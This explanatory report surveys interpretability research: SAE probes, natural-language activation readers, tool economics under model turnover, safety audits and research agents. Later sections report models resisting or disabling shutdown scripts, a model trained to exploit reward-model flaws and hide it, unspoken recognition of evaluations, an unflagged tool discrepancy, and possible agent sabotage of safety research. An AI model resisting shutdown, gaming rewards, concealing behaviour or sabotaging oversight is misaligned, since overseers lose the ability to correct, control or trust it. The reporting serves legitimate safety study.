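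They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts came from one dataset of harmful requests and another of harmless ones. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. They trained on 4,046 prompts and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

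The ordinary probe was almost perfect. The probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. An SAE probe with about 20 latents did well on the training prompts and on similar new ones but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

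Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activations x. If the reconstruction kept everything relevant, probes trained on x̂ should do as well as probes trained on x. The table gives the drop in performance.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
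| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these drops are on the same scale as the main scores, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored about

0.999 − 0.048 = 0.951

on unfamiliar prompts. It would have ranked about 49 pairs in 1,000 the wrong way round, compared with at most one for the ordinary probe. The SAE had apparently discarded something that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

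The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final test, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too. They also couldn't tell why the SAEs had failed. The dictionaries may have lacked important directions, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have done badly.

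Results from one task on one model would be a poor reason to abandon a method. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines and judging whether one statement follows from another. They simulated a researcher who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new examples. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added.

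With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't raise the average when examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. For data with wrong labels, where validation scores are unreliable, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and saw no meaningful gain. They made the same comparison on eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance in language, and the SAE probe often did worse.

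The two studies aren't fully independent, because two of the five people behind the larger one were also on the DeepMind team. Smith and colleagues mention other groups' poor results with SAEs in steering and in removing knowledge. They also mention tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which ordinary probes detected deception better than SAEs did. But an Anthropic group found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, where the evidence was spread over the whole prompt.

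In March 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it would give research on improving SAEs a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It didn't rule out returning to the subject.

Model turnover had almost nothing to do with this decision. The team had tested its SAEs on the models they were meant for, and nobody had ported them to other models. Gemma 2 was still the newest Gemma when Kantamneni and colleagues published their results in February. The SAEs would have performed worse than the same probes even if Google had never released another model.

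By December 2025 the team was giving another reason, more closely related to turnover. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that most existing techniques don't work well on the behaviours that now matter, because these involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. SAEs could still be run on newer models, but the important questions had become harder to answer.

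Later results have also cast doubt on the usual ways of grading SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that had to use random directions or random patterns of activity, and found that they scored nearly the same.

| Test | Trained SAEs | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the latents are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
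| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This resembles the experiment that discredited saliency maps, except that Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the tool instead of the model. The result means that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that SAEs have learned something about a model, though it doesn't establish that they learn nothing.

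### Why release another suite?

Nine months after announcing its decision, the same team released Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind attributes the release to a recent surge in researchers using SAEs to study how models work and to trace the circuits behind complex behaviour. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the lower priority and recommends the new dictionaries as a tool for the community.

A method can be worth supplying to users even if it is a poor subject for further research. The team had become less hopeful about improving SAEs, but other people had questions that existing SAEs could help with, and few of them could afford to train a suite.

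The disappointing tests also improved the new suite. While trying to help the SAEs compete, Smith and colleagues had settled on the method that the new suite uses for its chat dictionaries, which starts from the base model's. They had also worked on latents that are active on more than about a tenth of all tokens and often have no clear meaning. The usual sparsity penalty doesn't prevent these, because it depends only on how often latents are active on average. Suppose one pair of latents is active on 50 and 10 per cent of tokens, and another pair on 30 per cent each:

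0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26, but 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18

The usual penalty treats the pairs alike, but one that also counts the squares discourages the very active latent. Gemma Scope 2 uses a related penalty, so this research on methods was useful for the next generation of models even though the dictionaries it came from were not.

SAEs have lost some of their prestige, but they are still in use. Anthropic used SAE features in 2026 when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The researchers then estimated how much each SAE feature had contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool had returned anything, and Claude had relied more on this early answer than on the tool's. Outside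 the large laboratories, a May post on Neuronpedia's blog, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), announced more SAEs.

### Reading activations in words

That post mainly announced a different kind of tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the tool as a response to a practical difficulty with SAEs and circuit diagrams, which have taught researchers a lot but "don't speak for themselves".

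Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the tool from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the vector:

h → z → ĥ

Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbalizer does better when its text contains more of the information in h. SAEs are also trained to reconstruct h, but from a list of latents instead of a few paragraphs of text.

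This aim does not require the text to make sense to people, and early attempts sometimes produced gibberish. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the passages that the activations came from. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

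The most convincing evidence comes from a case that the researchers could check against training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

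They also looked for signs that Claude recognized tests without saying so. They read 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the texts mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rates seem to move in the right direction, but nobody can check what Claude believed, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that Claude recognized a fifth of the tests.

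In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model and to hide that it did so. With the new tool, agents could find the cause without seeing any training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But the SAE was at a disadvantage because it had to learn from general text that never mentioned the flaws, whereas the verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model and already had the relevant knowledge in its weights. An auditor could make the same copy, so the advantage is legitimate, but the result may be due more to that starting point than to sentences being better than latents. The choice of layer also affected the results. When the researchers attached the tool to a later layer, its texts no longer mentioned reward models.

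The verbalizer's texts often contain false details. Given a passage about Korean history, for example, it may name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found general themes more reliable than specifics, and they trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. They also checked several of their conclusions with SAE features, partly because a feature can't produce a made-up quotation, although its label can be misleading.

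The new tool is also expensive. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 powerful GPUs:

16 × 36 hours = 576 GPU-hours

This doesn't include the initial training on summaries. Using the tool also takes more compute than using an SAE, because each activation needs an explanation of about 500 tokens. Explaining a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take about five million tokens.

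None of this makes the tool better suited to turnover. The verbalizer and reconstructor are copies of one model, so a separately trained successor would need a new pair. Researchers could reuse the summaries, because they describe text, but would have to collect new activations and repeat the training. Existing pairs seem to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't study this carefully. If natural-language readers replace SAEs, it will be because people find them more useful on the same model.

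### Has a decade of methods failed?

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that interpretability findings have regularly caused excitement, but "none have stood the test of time". Their examples include image methods, BERT's neurons, SAEs and a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. In that study, researchers needed months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a short explanation without losing the rare cases in which a model is most likely to be dangerous.

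In each of their examples, researchers were disappointed by the results on the model they were studying. None describes a method that worked until the models changed. Turnover would make it harder to justify spending months on one behaviour of one model, as the Chinchilla work did, but the explanation it produced was already incomplete.

The essay leaves out probes. It also recommends representation engineering, a method close to probing and steering that Hendrycks helped develop, which reads and changes a model's properties through patterns across many neurons. The authors object mainly to explanations built up from neurons and circuits, and the methods they prefer are evidence that some ways of looking inside a network last.

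Three months later, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, published a more hopeful account, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He replies to sceptics in general and doesn't name the essay. He lists cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of analysing image classifiers to find a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads in transformers helped researchers design better state-space models.

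These examples are good evidence that interpretability has produced something, but weaker evidence that its methods last, because mostly the findings lasted. In the induction example, for instance, a finding about one architecture helped to improve another. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes successes easier to find.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no interpretability tool played a part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came soon afterwards, is a reasonable candidate. The discovery of the faulty translation data is another, though the problem it involved, a model switching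 to Russian, was minor. Both examples come from the company that made the model and applied the tools.

Hendrycks and Hiscott chose methods that had disappointed, while Potts chose successes. Feature visualization, attention maps, probes and SAEs are also a hand-picked sample, and four cases are too few to estimate a survival rate. They may not show how methods usually fall out of use either. When somebody refutes a method, there is a paper about it, but when people stop using one because they have moved to other models, there may be no record. A history that relies on published criticism will therefore tend to understate the effect of turnover.

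## When is a general tool worth more than an answer about one model?

A researcher could spend two years building a tool for all future models, or answering questions about a model that people use now. The tool is the better choice if it eventually saves more work than it takes to build and keep running on new models. That depends on how many models it is used on, how many questions researchers ask about each one, and how much time it saves on each question.

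### What a tool has to save

The calculation below is this report's own, and its figures are invented. It extends the earlier example, about the work a dictionary requires per question, to a long series of models. Work is measured in person-weeks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D | work to develop the method | 100 |
| p | work to make the first trained instrument | 20 |
| r | share of p that researchers save on each later model | 0 or 0.8 |
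| q | questions that researchers ask about each model | 15 |
| Δ | work that the tool saves per question | 2 |
| s | chance that the method survives each turnover | 0.8 or 0.7 |

A method that works on the first model has a chance s of still being useful on the second, s² on the third, and so on. Over n generations of models, the number it can be expected to serve is

N = 1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s)

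With s = 0.8 and three generations, for example, N is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. The tool saves qΔ on each model it serves, and every model after the first costs (1 − r)p. The tool therefore pays for itself if

NqΔ > D + p + (N − 1)(1 − r)p

With the figures in the table, this gives

r = 0: 30N > 120 + 20(N − 1), so N > 10

r = 0.8: 30N > 120 + 4(N − 1), so N > 4.46

The tool has to serve more than ten generations if researchers have to make each instrument from scratch, but about four and a half are enough if they can reuse most of the work. However, as n increases, sⁿ shrinks toward zero and N approaches a limit of 1/(1 − s), which is 5 for s = 0.8 and 3.3 for s = 0.7.

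| | s = 0.8 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reused (r = 0) | never pays | never pays |
| Most of the work reused (r = 0.8) | pays after ten generations | never pays |

In the one case where the tool saves time overall, it only just breaks even at the tenth generation, and the expected saving would be only 14 person-weeks even if people used it forever. At the average pace of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, ten generations would take almost nine years.

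The number of questions asked about each model makes a bigger difference. If researchers ask 30 instead of 15, the tool breaks even after 2.5 generations with nothing reused, or 2.1 with most of the work reused. Even at s = 0.7, it breaks even within four generations. If they ask only 7.5, the version with no reuse never breaks even, because each new instrument takes 20 weeks to make and saves 15. The version with reuse needs more than ten generations. Faster turnover can therefore make a tool less worthwhile even if the method always survives, because people have less time to ask questions about each model.

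This is a good reason to share tools and keep them simple enough that others will use them. The DeepMind team warns in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it."

Anyone who only wants to port an existing method faces an easier test, because somebody has already spent D. The next instrument is worth making if

qΔ > (1 − r)p

or 30 > 20 in the example, even with nothing reused. A team can therefore be right to stop developing a method and still make one more set of instruments with it, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope 2.

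### Which figures have evidence behind them?

The pace of turnover is the best documented part of the calculation, because developers announce their releases. The amount of computing needed to build a new tool is also fairly well known for the Gemma suites and some smaller dictionaries. The amount of labour is not well known, and it includes more than training the tool. For example, when Google DeepMind released the second Gemma suite, the teaching material for ARENA, a training course, also had to move to the new dictionaries.

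The evidence about r mostly concerns computation. Dictionaries often need little or no retraining after a small change to a model, but the best result for separately trained models in one family was a 30 to 50 per cent reduction in computation. The figure of 0.8 is therefore optimistic for a dictionary moved to a new generation. It may be realistic for a probe if the researcher still has the labelled examples, but then p is so small that r hardly matters.

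Researchers have measured Δ for only a few tasks. It should be measured against the best simple method available, and SAE probes saved nothing over ordinary probes on most of the tasks tried. If Δ is zero, the tool can't be worthwhile, however well it transfers. A tool can also have a large Δ for one type of question and none for another, so an average over all questions may be misleading.

The other three inputs are guesses. Nobody seems to have published a count of the questions a tool has helped answer, and citations are a poor substitute. The survival rate is also unknown and probably differs between methods. Using a single s also treats every turnover as equally risky, but a switch to a new architecture could make several methods unusable at once after years in which they all kept working.

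As for D, the DeepMind team gives no figure for the labour it put into SAEs. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability, the DeepMind team's approach. If each works 46 weeks a year, a tool that took 100 person-weeks would use 4 to 7 per cent of their annual effort. That is a modest share for the field, but a group of five would have to work on the tool full-time for 20 weeks.

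### What if the findings carry over too?

If models work in the same way, as universality suggests, an answer about one of them also holds for the next, and researchers have fewer questions left to ask. This reduces the need for general tools, even though shared features should make those tools easier to move between models.

Suppose that half of the answers about one model also hold for its successors. Each later model then raises only 7.5 new questions, on which the tool saves 15 weeks. Even if porting took no work at all, the condition would be

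30 + 15(N − 1) > 120, so N > 7

When models shared no answers and porting the tool took four weeks, the tool needed only 4.46 generations. Researchers are better off with shared answers, though they need the tool less, because they already know half of what they want to know about each new model before they start.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, treats the transfer of methods and the transfer of conclusions as separate problems. Methods may or may not transfer between models, and the same is true of conclusions, so there are four cases, each favouring a different use of time.

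| | Findings transfer | Findings don't transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods transfer** | Study one accessible model closely and check a sample of the answers on its successors | Build general tools, because each new model raises the old questions again |
| **Methods don't transfer** | Answer lasting questions while the method still works | Answer only the urgent questions about current models, with the cheapest methods |

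General tools have the greatest advantage in the top right case. One example is Google DeepMind's study of models that resist shutdown, although its only tools were reading and rewriting text. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before Gemini could finish them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction had priority. When the researchers said in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

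Palisade, another research group, later tried the same change on OpenAI's Codex models, and some still occasionally resisted. The test took little work to repeat, but the explanation for Gemini didn't fully account for the Codex models, so a researcher who relied on it would have been wrong about them.

Induction, which continues a repeated name, is closer to the bottom left. Mamba's circuit for it resembles the one in transformers, but researchers couldn't trace it by looking at attention heads. Earlier work on induction in transformers still helped, since they knew what to look for. The latents for known and unknown names are probably in the top left, at least among transformers. A circuit of attention heads would be in the bottom right if the next model had no attention and solved the task differently.

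These examples all come from the same field and the same few years, so it makes little sense to assign interpretability as a whole to one case, but a researcher can ask which case a particular question belongs in. Studying one model can probably show whether many models have a feature for percentage signs. But a fault that came from one model's training data, such as Claude's Russian replies, which came from mistranslated examples, may not exist in any other model.

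*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* puts most current work on safety in the top right. Its main exception is for people who expect future AI to be very different from language models. They might prefer topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, because answers about them are more likely to last.

### Why do researchers choose differently?

The DeepMind team's recommendations make sense if Δ is the input to worry about most. It advises researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything complicated, and to give an open-ended exploration about two weeks before checking for results. Suppose that only one in five promising ideas for a tool would save any work (another invented figure). Developing all five would take 500 person-weeks. Testing each for two weeks and developing only the good one would take

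5 × 2 + 100 = 110 person-weeks

This works only if two weeks are enough to recognize the good idea. One reader argued in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work by asking what it would be good for. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team's members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. They think some people should do it, but they expect researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

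If one idea in five is good but the two-week test misses it half the time, the labour the test saves may not make up for the lost tool. Nobody knows the real rate. The team's disappointment with SAEs is some evidence for testing early, but the unplanned discovery of the name latents supports research driven by curiosity.

The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five. At Gemma's average pace, five years is fewer than six generations, so the example tool with r = 0.8 and s = 0.8 would still be a net loss of work by then. This short horizon explains why the team prefers simple methods on current models. It doesn't consider GPT-2 small generally useful for exploration, because the results may be quirks of a small, old model.

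In a July 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin raised a related objection with Neel Nanda, who leads the team. Wiblin suggested that interpretability researchers learn about the models they have already studied, but the dangerous model is always the newest, and its architecture may be different. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, a new model might appear every few months. Nanda replied that interpretability is also AI research, so the same systems could speed it up. It also needs less computing power than most research on making models more capable, partly because someone can train an SAE or transcoder once and then use it many times with little further computation.

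His reply deals better with the work of building new instruments than with whether the methods will keep working. Rebuilding a dictionary quickly doesn't help if the dictionary can't describe how the new model reasons. In *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, a companion to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind says this is already partly true of reasoning models. Most methods for studying a model's internals examine the computation behind a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, each chosen partly at random. Researchers can still record the activations, but it is hard to know which ones to study.

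One new method treats each sentence of a model's reasoning as a step that depends on earlier sentences. Researchers can keep the text up to and including one sentence, generate the rest 100 times and count the correct answers, then repeat the process with that sentence removed. If the share of correct answers changes a lot, the sentence was important. Anyone who can generate text from a model and control how its reasoning begins can do this, whatever the model's architecture, but the method would be much less useful if models reasoned in vectors instead of words.

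In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more in favour of building a large general tool. He wants something like a brain scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a new model, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Such a tool would have a very large q, because developers could use it on every model and repeat it during training to see whether a fix had worked. It would also cost a lot to build. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case those features covered at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet.

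Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. Anthropic responded by investing more in interpretability, with the goal that it could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also proposed restricting chip exports to China. If democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems. This would give researchers more time with each model, which means a larger q in the calculation.

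His argument is about how useful a working scan would be, but it gives less reason to think any particular tool will become one. If time is as short as he fears, a method that needs ten model generations is a poor choice, and simple methods that work on the present model look better. A large developer can still reasonably do both, since it has enough people to spread the risk over several projects.

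Anthropic does answer many questions about particular models. Jack Lindsey's team of five, which worked on the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually starts from something puzzling about a new model and tries whatever tools are available. In another project, a team he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is, and found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. The team asked only afterwards whether strengthening the direction could protect a model against jailbreaks. Lindsey finds practical tasks useful mainly as a final check.

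The DeepMind team thinks this works for Lindsey because he has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. Model turnover keeps giving people inside a laboratory fresh questions, while an outsider may have to wait for open weights and then for somebody to make the dictionaries.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend pursuing scientific understanding and practical engineering together. Their review combines views that its individual authors, who include Lindsey and Nanda, may not share, so it is weak evidence that the field agrees on a particular balance. But it suggests that the disagreement is mostly about how to divide the effort. Barez and colleagues list six approaches, and pragmatic and ambitious interpretability are only two of them. Another studies how models acquire their features during training. It might help predict which findings will carry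 over, because a feature that training reliably produces for a known reason is likely to appear in the next model too.

### Auditing the next release

Safety audits are a separate case because they concern a model that the developer is about to release. An excellent explanation of the previous model can suggest what to look for, but the auditors still have to examine the new one. They also have a deadline, so a tool that would save a great deal of work over ten years is useless to them if it isn't ready in time.

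Suppose a model is released four weeks after its training ends. A tool that takes 20 person-weeks to build would occupy five people for all four weeks, even if they could divide the work, and leave no time to use it. If they could reuse 80 per cent of the work, one person could build it in four weeks, or four people in one. A high r is therefore worth more to auditors than the calculation suggests. Auditors can also start on the base model while other teams are still training the chat version, since dictionaries and probes made for the base model often still work on the chat version.

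Sharkey and colleagues think interpretability has a comparative advantage in auditing, and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests why. The developers couldn't easily write more realistic tests, because the model could apparently detect text that a language model had written. Steering the model had different weaknesses from improving the test data, so it could help where better data failed.

But the audit also shows how much of the work has to start again with each model. Besides the steering direction that worked, several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing back the misaligned behaviour, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand the difference. They also had to consider whether the direction that worked had added misalignment instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think it had, but auditors would need to check this again for every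 new model and direction.

Anthropic has also tested auditing methods by having one team deliberately give a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and having other teams try to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools, according to Amodei. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that, in what appears to be the same exercise, the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Auditors of a real model may have no such documents to find.

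How good a tool has to be depends on what the auditors want to establish. Amodei's scan would ideally find most problems of any kind. Google DeepMind's companion piece has a narrower aim. If a model has done something harmful, such as adding a security flaw to important code, researchers should be able to gather evidence on whether it was scheming or just confused, without having to prove that it is safe in every other respect. Existing tools are much closer to achieving the second aim than the first.

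Person-weeks are also a poor measure of an audit's benefit. A tool that finds one dangerous problem every other method missed could be worth more than years of work, even if it slowed the audit. It therefore makes sense for auditors to keep some methods that fail in different ways from the standard tests, and to practise with them on earlier models. Their findings about those models may soon be out of date, but they will also learn which methods work and how long they take.

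A probe can also be worth building for a single model if the developer uses it after release to monitor every request for misuse. This takes little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. The developer then uses the probe on millions of requests instead of 15 research questions. Turnover matters less here, as long as the developer can train a new probe before the next model goes into service.

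### How will AI agents change the cost?

Agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) can already write code, run experiments and label features, which should reduce p. But agents also speed up the alternatives, so general tools don't necessarily become a better investment.

If agents made all the work twice as fast, D, p and Δ would all halve, and the tool would still have to serve the same number of generations. The result changes only if agents speed up some parts of the work more than others. The table starts from the example with r = 0 and changes one thing at a time.

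| Effect of agents | Generations the tool must serve |
|---|---|
| None, or all work speeds up equally | more than 10 |
| New instruments take 4 weeks instead of 20 | more than 3.8 |
| The tool saves 1 week per question instead of 2, because working without it becomes faster | never pays |
| Researchers ask 30 questions per model instead of 15 | more than 2.5 |

Reading a model's reasoning and varying its prompts takes mostly labour, which agents could make very cheap. Making a suite of dictionaries also takes a lot of computing power. Nanda expects computing power to become the bottleneck as AI makes thinking and coding cheaper, because new chip factories take longer to build. That would favour reading and prompting over a large suite, although interpretability as a whole might still do well. But agents can ask far more questions than people have time for, which would favour tools with a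 low cost per question.

Nanda has seen some signs of faster research. He mentors about eight new researchers every six months, and thought his mid-2025 group was noticeably more productive than earlier ones, probably because of language models. He admits they may just have been unusually good. He also thinks coding assistants are better at writing new prototypes than at working in the huge, shared codebases used to train leading models, so interpretability might gain more than other AI research. This is an informed guess from more than a year ago.

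*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured more precisely how well agents do one part of the work, finding the right latent in an existing dictionary. It tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, tax filings and reports of medical symptoms. Each agent had to search the 131,072 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary built for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and choose the one that best represented the concept. The agent could write test sentences and see which latents were active on them, with no limit on attempts.

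To find a latent for Portuguese, for example, an agent needs to try English sentences about Portugal as well as Portuguese ones, or it may pick a latent for the country instead of the language. Tan and colleagues then scored the chosen latent in three ways. They compared its prominence among all the latents with that of a reference latent chosen by experts, measured how well it separated texts with the concept from misleading or unrelated ones, and tested whether steering with it brought the concept into the model's replies. The table gives the best agent's result on each measure.

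| Measure | Best agent | Expert's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | 75.4 | 100 (by definition) |
| Separating texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The first three results don't average to 65.8, the best overall score of any one agent, because different agents scored best on different measures. A score of 92.9 for separating texts means the latent was more active on the right text in roughly 96 per cent of pairs, compared with 99 per cent for the expert's. That accuracy may well be good enough for a first set of labels.

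The agents did much worse at steering. An automated judge rated how strongly the replies expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering with the expert's latents raised the rating by 2.3 points more than the controls did, compared with 1.3 points for the best agent's latents. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents have difficulty finding latents that affect what the model writes. However, the agents could only measure activations, not try steering, before they chose their latents, while at least some of the expert's came from a public list of latents for steering. The comparison therefore probably understates how well the agents would do with the same tools.

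The agents also often misread their own measurements. If a person has to check every label, agents save less work than their speed suggests. Better agents may need less checking, since scores closely followed the models' general ability (rank correlation 0.80). But no agent in this benchmark trained a dictionary or moved one to a new model, so most of the work of porting remains untested.

Other groups are trying to automate more of the process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that looks for new features and explains them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an agent that designs its own experiments on the parts of a circuit, and compares its explanations with those human researchers gave in six earlier studies. Matching a published explanation is an imperfect test, because the model behind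 the agent may have been trained on the paper. A new model will have no published explanation to draw on, so an agent's results on old models could make porting look easier than it is.

It is also unclear how much agents gain from interpretability tools. Barez and colleagues report that agents can use them, but that current ones such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, have not clearly helped. In Anthropic's test of natural-language readers, agents did benefit. If agents do just as well by talking to a model, Δ is close to zero for them, and faster porting won't make the tool worthwhile.

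Google DeepMind's companion piece argues for investing in automation now, so that interpretability can keep up if AI research accelerates. It suggests agents that investigate suspicious behaviour with a mix of tools. These agents could be expensive to run and still cost less than a human investigation.

Nanda also warns that a misaligned agent might sabotage safety research, which is harder to notice when the results depend on judgement. Interpretability depends partly on judgement, because researchers can repeat an experiment but also have to decide what it means. If an agent makes a probe for its own successor, people can test the probe on labelled examples. They would find it much harder to check millions of labels in a dictionary, or to notice that an important one was wrong.
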